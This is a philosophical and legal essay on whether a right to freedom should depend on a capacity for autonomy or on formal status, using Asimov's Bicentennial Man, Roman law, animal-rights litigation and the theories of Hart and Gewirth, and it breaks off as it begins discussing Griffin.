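# Should Freedom and Legal Rights Depend on a Capacity for Autonomy or on Formal Status?

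## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Courts and legislators mostly decide who is free by category. They treat a human being as free and an animal or a machine as property, without first asking what the individual can do. On a rival view, any being that can want a life of its own and pursue it has a claim to be free, whatever its species or origin. This report calls that view the capacity criterion, and uses "formal status" for any category that settles a being's legal position without an inquiry into its abilities. The choice between them affects people with severe cognitive disabilities, animals in captivity and, some lawyers think, artificial agents.

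Isaac Asimov's 1976 story *The Bicentennial Man* puts the two views before an imaginary court. Andrew Martin is a household robot whose wood carvings have earned a small fortune, half of it banked in his name. He asks to buy his freedom. Some objectors bring a class action to stop him, and their attorney's only argument, which he repeats whenever he can, is that the word "freedom" has no meaning for a robot because "Only a human being can be free." The family's younger daughter replies that for at least twenty years none of them has given Andrew an order he might not have followed of his own accord, but that any of them still could, since he is a machine that belongs to them. The judge asks Andrew what more he could do if he were free. Andrew answers that perhaps he could do nothing more, but he would do it with greater joy. It seems to him that "only someone who wishes for freedom can be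 free," and he wishes for it. The judge, who has already admitted that no precedent binds him and that everyone assumes only a man may enjoy freedom, rules that nobody may withhold freedom from a thing that has "a mind advanced enough to grasp the concept and desire the state." A World Court eventually upholds the ruling.

The fictional ruling states a demanding version of the capacity criterion in one sentence. Andrew must have an idea of freedom as well as a desire for it. A dog that throws itself at a gate wants to be on the other side, but it presumably has no idea of freedom. Other versions are less strict. The animal-rights lawyer Steven Wise required only what he called practical autonomy, meaning that a being can desire something, act on purpose to get it, and sense, even dimly, that it is the one who wants it.

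F. Patrick Hubbard (2011) set a more demanding test for a case almost identical to Andrew's, in which a large computer system or other artefact asks to be treated as a person instead of as property. He complained that jurists had never analysed such a case in detail. He argued that the artefact should have a legal right to personhood if it can interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication, if it has a sense of being a self and cares about achieving its plan for its life, and if it can live in a community with other persons on terms of at least mutual self-interest. Because of this last condition, Hubbard's test would exclude a mind that wanted freedom but could not live alongside anyone else, although Asimov's court would grant it freedom.

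### Sorting by category

Roman law is the classic example of the other approach. In his second-century textbook, *The Four Commentaries of Gaius*, the jurist Gaius wrote that the principal division in the law of persons is that all men are either free or slaves. Free men are either freeborn, meaning free by birth, or freedmen, meaning released from slavery. Whether someone was free therefore depended on their birth or release, not on their mental capacities.

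This does not fit easily with the definition of freedom in Justinian's *Institutes*, the sixth-century successor to Gaius's book. Fordham University's *Book I. Of Persons*, an English version of its opening part, defines freedom as "the natural power of doing what we each please", unless force or law prevents us. A capable slave had this natural power, though not permission to use it, while a freeborn baby was free despite having very little of it.

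The modern categories are person and property. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Simon Chesterman (2026) writes that the vast majority of legal systems recognise two sorts of person: natural persons, who qualify by being human, and juridical persons, to which the law has granted certain rights and duties. Companies are the usual juridical persons, but temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador have also received the status. A river has no desires, so its legal status can hardly have depended on its abilities. Chesterman thinks a state could give an AI system this status too, though he argues that none should at present.

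Visa Kurki points out in *Legal Personhood* (2023) that the Roman jurist Gaius discussed slaves under both persons and things, and probably never meant the two headings to exclude each other. Kurki traces the strict modern division between persons and things to Renaissance scholars such as Hugues Doneau, and follows it from them to Kant, Hegel and the German jurist Savigny. John Austin, who had studied in Bonn, brought it into English legal thought.

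Formal status can mean species, legal category or origin, and people often confuse the three. The attorney in Andrew's case relies on species. Legal category is what a court or statute has made a being, such as a slave, property, a company or a citizen. Origin is how the being came to exist, by birth or by manufacture. All three count against Andrew, who is non-human, owned and manufactured, so the attorney never has to say which he would insist on if the other two did not apply. The three do not always go together. A Roman slave was human and had been born, but was still property. A laboratory chimpanzee was also born and is property, but is not human. A company is neither human nor born, but is a person in law. An argument against one kind of formal status may therefore leave the others intact. Someone could give up the idea that only humans can be free and still believe that no manufactured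 thing can be.

A legislature can change a being's legal category, but not its species or the manner of its birth. For example, a legislature made the category of slave and can abolish it. Calling a being property therefore describes its lack of a right to freedom but can hardly justify it, because the dispute is over whether the being ought to be property.

### What freedom consists of

Freedom here means that nobody owns the being, that nobody confines it without justification, and that it directs its own life within the law. These call for different legal protections. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) broke rights down into four basic elements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry defines as follows:

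- A has a claim that B do something if and only if B owes A a duty to do it.
- A has a privilege to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it.
- A has a power if and only if A can alter someone's legal position, A's own or another's.
- B has an immunity against A if and only if A lacks the ability to alter B's legal position.

Protection against ownership is essentially an immunity, meaning that no sale, capture or inheritance can turn the being into property. Protection against confinement is a claim, which places a duty on everyone, including officials, not to lock the being up without a good legal ground. People enforce this claim through habeas corpus, the court procedure that requires a custodian to justify holding someone, and lawyers for captive animals have tried to use it too. Self-direction combines privileges, such as going where one likes, with powers, such as making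 a contract.

A legal system can grant any of these without the rest. A convicted prisoner has no owner but is confined. Kurki gives the example of medieval outlaws in England and Sweden, who lost their rights but could not legally be owned. Under the English doctrine of coverture, a married woman was not owned, but her husband took permanent possession of her moveable goods and managed her land, though he needed her consent to dispose of it. Roman slaves, by contrast, were owned but could hold property with their master's permission, and slaves in the American South before the Civil War could appeal against criminal convictions.

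Asimov saw the difficulty. After the ruling, Andrew's old master promises to give him no more orders, but the court has left the master responsible for him, and Andrew is still built to obey human beings. Years later two young men meet him on the road, learn that he has no owner, order him to undress and lie down, and discuss taking him apart. One of them asks who could object, since they would not be damaging property. The ruling has removed the protection Andrew had as property and given him no other protection against strangers. Orders that harm robots are forbidden only after a second campaign wins a new statute, which has exceptions and is weakly enforced.

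Kurki designed his account of legal personhood for cases like this. On what he calls the Orthodox View, anything that holds legal rights or duties, or has the legal capacity to hold them, is a legal person. He objects that this view gives the wrong answer in cases about which nearly everyone agrees. Welfare statutes plausibly give animals some rights, and slaves had some too, yet lawyers usually classify neither as persons. The mere capacity to hold rights isn't enough either. If a woman could enter contracts and own property, but anyone could hit or kill her without consequences, Kurki thinks it would be strange to call her a legal person.

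He proposes instead that personhood is a bundle of separable elements, as lawyers often say of ownership. The passive elements, which require no skill of the holder, include protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity, the capacity to own property, protection from being owned, and remedies such as standing in court. The active elements are legal responsibility for one's wrongs and the competence to manage one's affairs without a representative. An infant normally has all the passive elements and none of the active ones, and an adult of sound mind has both. A being may have only some of these elements, and no exact number of them makes it a person.

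Raffael Fasel finds the theory needlessly complicated in *Shaving Ockham* (2021), a review of Kurki's earlier book on it. He suggests defining a legal person as a holder of fundamental rights, meaning protections of basic interests that competing interests cannot easily override and that the holder or a representative can enforce in court. This definition gives the right result in the agreed cases, since slaves and animals had at most thin rights, while infants have fundamental ones. Fasel's definition of "legal person" is shorter and may well be better, but the bundle is more useful for the question of freedom because one can take each protection in it and ask whether that protection should depend on a capacity.

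### Two theories of what rights are for

Will theorists hold that a right protects its holder's choices by giving the holder control over someone else's duty. The holder can insist on the duty, waive it or enforce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes H. L. A. Hart's description of the holder as "a small scale sovereign". If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has a right because he can demand payment or let her off. On this theory, only beings that can make such choices have rights, so some form of the capacity criterion follows from the meaning of "right".

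Interest theorists hold that a right protects some aspect of its holder's well-being, a definition that Maija Aalto-Heinilä, in *Animal Rights and the Argument from Marginal Cases*, takes from the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer. They agree that Ali has a right to the money, but their reason is that receiving it is normally good for him. The two theories disagree about whether a newborn baby has a right not to be assaulted. The baby can neither insist on other people's duty not to hurt her nor waive it, so a strict will theorist must say that the law protects her without giving her a right. An interest theorist would say that she clearly has one. By the same reasoning, a being that had never thought about freedom could have a right to it if captivity is bad for that being.

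It is doubtful that much depends on this, and a definition of "right" seems a poor basis for deciding whom others may keep in a cage. Kurki accepts that will theorists can keep all of the baby's protections and call them something other than rights. In an earlier chapter, *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, he also observed that if holding rights makes something a person, neither theory matches the lawyers' list of persons. The interest theory includes foetuses, which have rights against certain forms of abortion, and the will theory excludes infants.

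### Three meanings of "depend on"

The claim that freedom depends on a capacity for autonomy may mean that the capacity is sufficient for a right to freedom. Any being with the capacity then has the right, and a being without it may still have the right on some other ground. The claim may instead mean that the capacity is necessary, so any being without it has no right to freedom. Or it may mean that beings with more of the capacity have a right to more freedom.

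A two-year-old girl wants things all day and fights anyone who holds her back, but she does not yet grasp the concept of freedom, so she does not pass the test from Asimov's courtroom. Whether she still has a right to be free depends on how the capacity being tested relates to that right. If the capacity is sufficient, the test doesn't settle the question, because her claim may rest on her being human, on her ability to suffer, or on something else. If the capacity is necessary, she has no right to freedom, and a man who bought her would not violate one. If freedom is proportionate to the capacity, she has a right to it to some extent, with a stronger claim than a newborn's and a weaker one than her mother's.

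Andrew and the judge differ on this point. Andrew says that only someone who wishes for freedom can be free. That makes the wish necessary but not sufficient, so he could wish for freedom and still have no right to it. The judge repairs the argument by ruling that the capacity is sufficient. This defeats the attorney's claim that being human is necessary, because a single non-human with a right to freedom refutes it. The ruling takes no rights away from a human being who cannot grasp the concept, since it does not make the capacity necessary.

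Existing law applies none of the three readings consistently to the two-year-old. Nobody can own her, whatever her abilities. Her parents or guardians sign for her and largely decide where she lives until she reaches an age at which the law presumes that she can decide for herself. Capacity is in effect necessary for the active part of Kurki's bundle and irrelevant to the passive part. A critic who complains that the capacity criterion would allow infants to be sold and a defender who replies that nobody lets infants sign contracts can therefore both be right, because the critic is thinking about ownership and the defender about self-direction.

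## What it means to desire and pursue autonomy

The two-year-old who fails the test from Asimov's courtroom passes Steven Wise's easily. She wants things, goes after them, and leaves nobody in doubt that it is she who wants them. People call both of these tests of autonomy, and they use the same word for abilities that neither test requires. This makes it easy to show that a being has a modest ability and then claim a right for it that really goes with a grander one. There are at least five abilities to keep apart, listed roughly from the least demanding to the most:

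- Sentience is the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad.
- Practical autonomy is the ability to pursue one's desires with some sense that they are one's own.
- A desire for freedom as such requires a being to grasp the idea of being free and to want that condition, as distinct from wanting things that freedom makes possible.
- Reflective autonomy is the ability to assess one's own desires and to endorse or reject them.
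- Moral autonomy is the ability to govern one's conduct by moral reasons and to answer for it.

### Sentience

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought we should ask whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) made this the standard modern argument for taking animals' interests seriously. A being is sentient if some of what happens to it feels good or bad, even if it has no plans or view of itself.

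Many people find this hard to accept because the word "consciousness" is ambiguous. Browning and Veit (2025) point out that people often use it to mean an ability to reflect on one's own mental states, which may be unique to humans. Anyone who uses the word that way and thinks suffering requires consciousness will conclude that an animal with no self-awareness cannot suffer. That conclusion doesn't follow if "consciousness" means only that the animal feels something.

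Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, argues that every sentient being is also an agent, able to act intentionally. He starts from the widely held theory that a sensation is pleasant only if one desires it for its own sake. A fruit grower who tastes a cherry merely to find out whether the crop is ripe wants the taste, but getting it does not give him pleasure. If the theory is right, a being that feels pleasure must have desires, and a desire together with some representation of how to satisfy it can move the being to act. Wilcox also holds that every agent is sentient.

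If feeling pain already involves wanting it to stop, then sentience brings with it most of what Wise requires, and only the sense of self is additional. But it seems at least as natural to say that we want pain to stop because it hurts. In that case, a creature could conceivably feel things and want nothing, though there may be few such creatures, or none.

### Practical autonomy

Wise set out his definition in *Drawing the Line*, his 2002 book on which animals should have legal rights. As the law professor Richard Cupp (2007), in *A Dubious Grail*, quotes it, a being has practical autonomy, and with it a right to personhood and basic liberty, if she meets three conditions:

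1. She can desire.
2. She can intentionally try to fulfil her desires.
3. She has enough of a sense of self to understand, even dimly, that it is she who wants something and she who is trying to get it.

The requirement of intention excludes reflexes. A newborn's fingers close round anything that touches her palm, but she isn't trying to hold it. The requirement of a self is less clear. Wise, in *An Argument for the Basic Legal Rights of Farmed Animals* (2008), adds that the definition implies consciousness and sentience, but not necessarily self-consciousness. Yet it is not obvious how a being could understand that she is the one who wants something without being conscious of herself.

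Part of the answer may be that there are several kinds of self-awareness. The philosopher David DeGrazia distinguishes awareness of one's own body and actions, of one's place in a group, and of one's own mental states. A cat stalking a bird must be aware of her body in some way, or she could not place her paws. Wise presumably had something like this in mind. But wanting is a mental state, and "even dimly" doesn't specify how much awareness of it he required, which is where people disagree about animals.

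Wise deliberately left moral abilities out of his definition of practical autonomy. In *Dismantling the Barriers to Legal Rights for Nonhuman Animals* (2001), he argues that if basic rights required a moral sense or a sense of justice, hundreds of millions of humans would be ineligible. He required more than sentience because he thought judges already treat autonomy as a ground of liberty and ignore suffering when they decide who has basic rights. Cupp quotes him as saying that if he were "Chief Justice of the Universe" he might make the capacity to suffer sufficient. His definition is therefore partly a litigator's choice, and he would not have been much troubled by an argument that it draws the moral line in the wrong place.

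The philosopher Tom Regan had already proposed a slightly weaker definition than Wise's, without the explicit sense of self. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he said that individuals have preference autonomy if they have preferences and can initiate action to satisfy them. Regan based rights on more than this. He gave them to any "subject-of-a-life", a being that has, among other things, beliefs, memory, feelings, a sense of its own future and a welfare of its own. In a later text with the same title, he writes that there is abundant reason to count birds as such subjects and that fish may be too. He adds that how well a human's or an animal's life goes depends partly on the harmonious satisfaction of its preferences, so for Regan acting on one's preferences is also part of living well.

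Beauchamp and Wobber (2014), in *Autonomy in chimpanzees*, define autonomy as liberty, the absence of controlling influences, together with agency, self-initiated intentional action. They argue that chimpanzees have both. They distinguish autonomy in this sense, which is a psychological matter, from a right to autonomy, which is a moral one. Of the two conditions, only agency can serve as a test of who deserves to be free, because an owner could make a chimpanzee fail the liberty condition by controlling her closely enough.

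### Wise's numbers

*Drawing the Line* gives each kind of animal an "autonomy value" between 0 and 1. Wise borrowed the scale from Donald Griffin, the zoologist who founded the study of animal minds known as cognitive ethology. Griffin's figures express how likely it is that an animal feels, wants, acts intentionally or knows that it has a self. Wise divided the scale into four categories:

- Animals at 0.90 or above clearly have practical autonomy and should have basic liberty rights.
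- Animals between 0.50 and 0.90 may have it, and those above 0.70 should have rights as a precaution.
- Animals at exactly 0.50 are those about which too little is known. Wise thought that this was probably the great majority.
- Animals below 0.50 are not entitled to rights, though he did not think that people could therefore treat them however they liked.

Famous Trials' *Comparing Species*, a web page on the scale, lists chimpanzees at 0.98. Cupp reports 0.78 for an African grey parrot, 0.68 for a dog and 0.59 for honeybees. Bonobos, gorillas, orangutans and bottlenose dolphins are also in the top category with chimpanzees. Salon's review of *Drawing the Line* (2002) places elephants just below parrots but above the line for rights, so their value must lie between 0.70 and 0.78.

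Wise reached these figures by judgement rather than a formula. He collected evidence about whether an animal can recognise itself in a mirror, keep track of a hidden object, understand what others see or know, and use symbols. He used his four-year-old son Christopher as the standard of comparison, and Hoffman and Hoffman note in *Drawing the Line*, a review of the book, that Christopher represents humans at the top of the scale. Most of the other chapters also concern named individuals. The Christian Science Monitor's *Don't slander your parrot* lists Echo the elephant, Koko the gorilla and Alex the parrot, and notes that only the honeybees are unnamed. Wise was more confident about animals that behaved more like us and were more closely related to us.

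Cupp's main objection is false precision, and it is plainly right. Scientists do not agree on what consciousness is, let alone on which animals have it, so using two decimal places overstates what anyone knows. Combining the conditions is also a problem. Someone who is 90% sure that an animal meets each of Wise's three conditions, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 73% sure that it meets all three. Slightly less confidence in any one of them would then put the animal below the threshold.

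The cut-off at 0.70 is harder still to defend. Wise justified it by the precautionary principle of environmental law, which favors caution when serious harm is possible. Cupp replies that courts do the reverse, since they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the law and usually require that person to show that something is more likely than not. If Wise's numbers mean what he says, honeybees, at 0.59, meet this ordinary civil standard of proof but fail his supposedly more cautious one. A principle of caution might support a line at 0.50 or lower. It is hard to see how it could support one at 0.70, unless Wise doubted the figure for bees or did not want to ask a judge to free them.

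Some of the figures also depend on which species researchers have studied and what they tested. Salon attributes the dog's score partly to a shortage of formal studies, and Wise remarked that it wouldn't take much to push dogs to 0.70. Famous Trials adds that any species that passes the mirror test should get at least 0.90. An Asian elephant called Happy passed it in 2006, after the book came out, although Kinnu's *Animal Consciousness* notes that two other elephants in the same test did not. Wise's figure was for African elephants, but under his rule Happy's performance alone would lift her species into the top category. Nautilus' *The New Science of Animal Minds* says that the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, may also have passed, which would rank it above Alex.

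All this might be tolerable if the numbers were only rough statements of confidence, because confidence should change when new studies appear. But readers easily mistake them for amounts of autonomy, and Salon describes the scale as running from stimulus-response machines to full autonomy. Wise encouraged this reading in 2008 when he suggested giving animals liberties in proportion to how closely they approach practical autonomy. A 78% chance that Alex has the whole capacity is different from certainty that he has 78% of it. The first is a reason for caution, but only the second could be a reason for proportional liberties. Birch et al. (2020) argue that even consciousness does not fit on a single scale, and practical autonomy, which combines consciousness with other abilities, seems even less suited to one.

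### Wanting to leave a cage and wanting to be free

A dog that throws itself at a gate gets what it wants when someone opens the gate and it runs through. Its owner can still call it back, shut it in tomorrow or sell it, but the dog's desire did not concern the owner's power to do these things.

Asimov's robot Andrew is in the opposite position. He has no unwelcome orders to escape, but he wants nobody to be entitled to give him any. The family's kindness cannot satisfy this desire because the family could stop being kind.

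A being can desire only what it can represent. A dog that wants to get past a gate can see, smell or remember the other side. Wilcox notes that philosophers disagree about whether animals have concepts, and he argues that simpler representations may be enough to give them reasons to act. Such representations are surely enough for the dog to want to get past the gate. But a being can't see or smell the status of being nobody's property, which is a fact about what other people are permitted to do, including things they will never actually do. To want that status, a being needs a general idea that applies to a cage, a leash and a bill of sale, and it has to see that the idea applies to its own case.

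One can want something that is in fact freedom without wanting it *as* freedom, just as a man can want to marry his neighbour, who happens to be a spy, without wanting to marry a spy. A tiger pacing an enclosure may want room to roam, which freedom would provide, without wanting freedom as such. Even an animal that can say it wants to leave a place may not want freedom. Salon reports that when Alex, a parrot who knew about a hundred words, was left at the vet's for surgery, he called after his keeper, "I want to go back." He wanted to leave the vet's so that he could return to his keeper, and therefore to captivity.

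A being might grasp one part of freedom without grasping the rest. Suppose a chimpanzee has lived in several cages and resists going into any new one. She seems to want more than to get out of a particular cage, and we might credit her with a rudimentary idea of confinement, which she can see and feel. She could have that idea without having any notion of ownership.

Asimov's judge is the clearest advocate of the capacity to desire and pursue autonomy as a ground for freedom. Beyond practical autonomy, this capacity involves objecting to the power that someone else holds, even when that person is not using it.

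### Reflective autonomy

In a 1971 essay, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", Harry Frankfurt argued that persons are distinctive because they care which of their desires move them. Sider explains Frankfurt's terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. One's will is the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a second-order volition is a wish for a certain desire to be one's will. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who would like to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients, but does not want the craving to make him take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire to crave the drug, but no second-order volition for that craving to be his will.

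Frankfurt compared two addicts. One hates his addiction and doesn't want to act on his craving, but it is too strong for him. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, takes the drug and has no view about whether he should want it. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, neither has free will on this theory, because the unwilling addict has a will he doesn't want and the wanton has no second-order volitions for his will to match.

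Wantons can reason about how to get what they want, so a clever animal could have practical autonomy and still be a wanton. According to lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and children as wantons, and therefore not as persons. The notes call this a bit stipulative, since most of us would still call an adult human with no second-order volitions a person. Frankfurt was writing about free will. Both addicts lack it on his account, but nobody thinks this makes it permissible to buy and sell them.

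In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin developed a similar idea into a theory of autonomy, which he defined as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and desires, and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. He also set a requirement for how this reflection comes about, which he called procedural independence. If a hypnotist has made someone approve of her desires, her approval does not make them her own.

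Dworkin used the story of Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens and had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. The crew restrict his liberty by leaving him tied up when the Sirens sing and he wants to get loose, but they respect his autonomy, because he had decided beforehand that he did not want that desire to govern him. A being with only practical autonomy could not give such an instruction. If she struggles against the ropes, nobody can weigh her struggling against her own considered judgement, because she has none.

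### Moral autonomy

Immanuel Kant understood autonomy as self-legislation, in which the will obeys a law it gives itself through reason rather than following an authority or its own appetites. He gives the example of a man who needs money and considers promising to repay a loan, knowing that he will not. The man has to ask whether he could will that everyone in difficulty do the same. He could not, because nobody would then believe such promises, so he must reject the plan however much he wants the money.

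Autonomy in Kant's sense involves more than assessing one's desires. A gangster could examine his greed carefully and endorse it without asking whether it is permissible to act on it. He probably has the ability to ask, so Kant would hold him accountable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* explains that Kant thought animals have no will in his sense, and so are not autonomous and have no intrinsic value.

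Regan thought it a mistake to treat Kant's sense of "autonomy" as the only one, since animals that cannot consult a moral law can still act on their preferences. Christine Korsgaard, a leading contemporary Kantian, agrees with Kant that only human beings, as far as we know, govern themselves by thoughts about what they ought to do. She accepts that only they have obligations, but she thinks animals still have a claim on us. When we insist on our rights, she argues, we protect our ability to choose, but we also care about what we choose, and we claim that what is good for us matters because it is good for us. An animal also has a good of its own and experiences it, so she concludes that consistency requires us to treat it as an end in itself.

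For Korsgaard, autonomy explains why human beings can be bound by a law, but not whom that law protects. Kant did not draw this distinction for animals, and a strict Kantian could answer that human welfare matters only because it is the welfare of rational beings. That answer would need further argument, because a toothache does not seem to matter less to us when we are too tired to reason.

### Six cases

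The following results show roughly which of the five capacities particular beings have. The program is a simple one that represents its surroundings and works out how to reach a goal, and we stipulate that it has no feelings.

| | Sentience | Practical autonomy | Desire for freedom as such | Reflective autonomy | Moral autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
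| Four-year-old | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Newborn | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Adult with advanced dementia | Yes | Disputed | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Elephant | Yes | Probably, but disputed | No good evidence | Probably not | Disputed |
| Planning program | No | Disputed | No | No | No |

A "yes" for the typical adult means only that she is able to want freedom. The four-year-old's case is less clear. If she tells an older cousin that he isn't her boss, she seems to object to his authority and not just to his order. If she asks her father to put the biscuits out of reach so that she won't eat them, she appears to want not to act on one of her own desires, though Frankfurt would call her a wanton. She may also refuse to hit someone because it would hurt them, which is a moral reason, but no legal system would hold her responsible if she did hit someone.

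Cupp quotes Wise as saying that a normal child has practical autonomy at eight months, so a newborn fails to meet even his modest standard. According to Kinnu, most children do not pass the mirror test until about eighteen months. Wise evidently treated passing that test as strong evidence of practical autonomy, but not as a requirement for it.

Advanced dementia varies from person to person. A woman who pushes away a spoon and reaches for her daughter's hand seems to have desires and act on them. It is harder to tell whether she still has a sense of herself as the one who wants these things. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, and not merely crave them, after they have lost the ability to plan their lives. This capacity to value would be a remnant of reflective autonomy, though her argument is stronger for the earlier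 stages of the disease.

Wise wrote in 2008 that African elephants probably have practical autonomy or at least come close. In *What If Animals Are Moral Agents?*, Bryant (2024) raises animals' possible moral agency as a question for lawyers. Moral autonomy has two parts, and an elephant might have one of them. If she helps an injured companion out of concern, she arguably acts for a moral reason. But she might still be unable to examine that reason, and it might be unfair to blame her if she walked past. An elephant could therefore have part of moral autonomy, the most demanding of the five capacities, without having reflective autonomy, so the five are only roughly in order.

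The program raises the opposite problem. If a desire is an internal state that represents a goal and steers behaviour towards it, the program has desires and acts on them. Its record of its own position and battery level might also count as a dim sense of self. Wise would exclude the program because he took sentience to be implicit in practical autonomy, and Wilcox would do so because he thinks that nothing without feelings can act intentionally. Someone who disagrees with both could count it as practically autonomous. A program that could also represent that it had an owner and revise its own goals would raise the same dispute in the last three columns.

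## The argument from capacity to a right to freedom

Four lines are enough to state the case for the capacity criterion:

1. Typical adults have a right to freedom because they can direct their own lives.
2. A being's species, legal category and origin have no bearing on that reason.
3. We must treat like cases alike.
4. Therefore, any being that can direct its own life has a right to freedom.

Hardly anyone denies that typical adults have a right to freedom, so the controversial part of premise 1 is its claim about why they have it. Someone might say that adults have the right because they are human, or because people without it tend to be miserable. The explanation from misery fails when taking away someone's freedom would make her happier. Suppose a man could make his neighbour healthier and, on the whole, happier by taking over her money, her meals and her choice of friends. Most of us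 think he would still have no right to move her into his house and lock the door. Her welfare cannot explain this, since he would improve it. A better explanation is that she is able to run her own life. An interest theorist can reply that she has an interest in running it herself, however badly she does so. But that interest presupposes the ability, so the reply supports the premise.

One intuition about one case is a weak defence, but H. L. A. Hart, Alan Gewirth and James Griffin each offered a more general one. They disagree about which ability the right depends on, and this affects who has it.

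### Hart: the freedom that other rights presuppose

In his 1955 essay "Are There Any Natural Rights?", Hart argued that if anybody has any moral rights, then all men have an equal natural right to be free. He attributed this right to "any adult human being capable of choice", in the absence of special conditions. Under this right, other people must not coerce or restrain him, except to prevent coercion or restraint, and he may do anything that does not coerce, restrain or aim to injure others.

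Hart started from the view that having a right means having a justification for controlling what someone else does. Suppose Maria promises to help Ali move house on Saturday. Ali can now insist that she turn up. *Hart on Natural Rights*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, explains why Hart found such cases revealing. If Maria had not been free to spend Saturday as she liked, she would have had nothing to give up, and Ali would not have needed a promise to control her day. Other rights arise without a promise, as when people who have restricted themselves by keeping to common rules demand the same restraint from others. Hart thought that these demands restore an equal distribution of freedom. He also thought that people who claim a right against the whole world, such as a right to speak their minds, appeal directly to the equal right to be free.

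The argument is weakest in its claim that the right to freedom is equal. The Pomona notes accept that promises make sense only between people who already have some freedom, but a lord and a peasant could exchange promises even under rules that gave the lord far more freedom to begin with. Hart discussed a similar case, a racist who believes that members of another race owe him obedience. He admitted that such a morality would be coherent, but he denied that the racist was claiming a right, because the racist's belief would entitle any member of his race to obedience and not him in particular. The notes reject this answer, and they seem correct, because when we claim a right to speak our minds, we also claim it as members of a large group.

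The part of the argument that survives is still useful. Anyone who takes promises, contracts and consent seriously already treats people who can choose as free unless something justifies limiting their freedom, and abandoning that assumption would mean abandoning much of ordinary morality.

Hart's argument depends on Maria being able to decide how to spend Saturday and to bind herself, by promising, to spend it on Ali's boxes. It does not seem to depend on her being human, so it would apply equally well to a Martian who could do both. It is less clear that it would apply to a dog, since a dog can choose but cannot promise.

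### Gewirth: from having a purpose to having a right

Alan Gewirth, who taught philosophy at the University of Chicago, wanted to prove more than Hart did. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that even a burglar who cares about nobody else contradicts himself if he denies that all agents have a right to freedom. Each step in his derivation states what the agent must accept from his own point of view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* and Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021) number the steps slightly differently, but the agent's reasoning is roughly this:

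1. I act for a purpose.
2. My purpose is good, in the minimal sense that I think it worth achieving.
3. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, because without them I could not succeed in any purpose.
4. I must therefore have both.
5. I have a right to both.
6. I have these rights simply because I am an agent with purposes.
7. All agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

Freedom here means controlling one's behaviour by one's own informed and unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health and whatever else one generally needs to act successfully. Gewirth called the right in step 5 prudential because the agent claims it only to protect his own pursuits. It becomes a moral right in step 7, when he must recognise the same claim in everyone else.

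Most of the controversy is about the agent's step from "I must have freedom" to "I have a right to it", because people need many things they have no right to. In an appendix to *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth defends the step by supposing that the agent denies having the right. Since a right for one person implies duties for others, the agent must also deny that other people ought to leave his freedom alone. He must then accept that they may take it away, and therefore that it is permissible for him to lack it. This contradicts his earlier claim that he must have it.

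The philosopher Martin Golding doubted that there is a contradiction here, because "I must have freedom" expresses a need, whereas "they may take it" expresses a moral permission. Gewirth replied that both statements are prescriptions based on the agent's own requirements for acting. Golding also found the idea of a prudential right unintelligible, and thought that self-interested people could speak of rights only after agreeing on some rules. Gewirth answered that slaves claimed rights against masters who had agreed to nothing. This is a good reply to the point about agreement, but it is a weaker defense of prudential rights, because a slave who says that he has a right to be free is surely making a moral complaint.

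Golding's best objection was that the burglar need not say that others may interfere with him, because he can refuse to use words like "right", "ought" and "may" altogether. Gewirth had raised this objection against himself in *Reason and Morality*. He conceded that it would be conclusive if an agent could do without all such words, but argued that no agent can. If something threatens the burglar's life and he can escape only by running, he must think "I ought to run". He must therefore think that he ought to be free to run, and so that everyone else ought at least not to stop him. Because his survival depends on this restraint, he regards it as something they owe him, and he has a right to what others owe him.

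This argument probably doesn't work. If two men are lost in a desert with enough water for one, each ought, for his own sake, to drink it, and each would like the other to keep away. But each can see that the other has the same reason to interfere, so each can demand that the other hold back without believing that the other ought to. If a prudential right is only a demand of this kind, then extending it to everybody shows that every agent has grounds to demand freedom, which the burglar can accept without having to stop burgling.

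Even if every step were sound, the argument would show that all rational agents must *accept* that all agents have these rights, which is not quite the same as showing that all agents have them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the difference has no practical importance, because nobody could have a better reason to respect a right than being logically required to accept it. That seems fair, and the problem is earlier in the derivation.

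Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, acknowledges the widespread scepticism about Gewirth's argument and asks what follows if only its least controversial part is sound, in which agents come to see freedom and well-being as necessary goods. He argues that agents must then interpret human rights in line with Gewirth's principle, or else deny that human beings are equal in dignity and rights. This version doesn't have to persuade the burglar that other people have rights. But it assumes equality among human beings instead of proving it, so by itself it can't show whether non-humans have the same rights.

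Gewirth's own conclusion does apply more widely. A chimpanzee who strips a twig to fish for termites has a purpose and needs freedom to pursue it. She could not follow the derivation, but she would not have to, because its conclusion is that people who can follow it must respect every agent. An opponent could still deny that her choice is informed enough to count as action in Gewirth's sense.

### Griffin: the ability to choose a worthwhile life

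In *On Human Rights* (2008), James Griffin proposed that human rights protect what he called normative agency, the ability to form a picture of a good life and to try to live it. He complained that people claim human rights to almost anything and that nobody has a settled way of telling genuine ones from spurious ones. He did not attempt a proof, but looked for an account that would explain the central rights and give the term a definite meaning.

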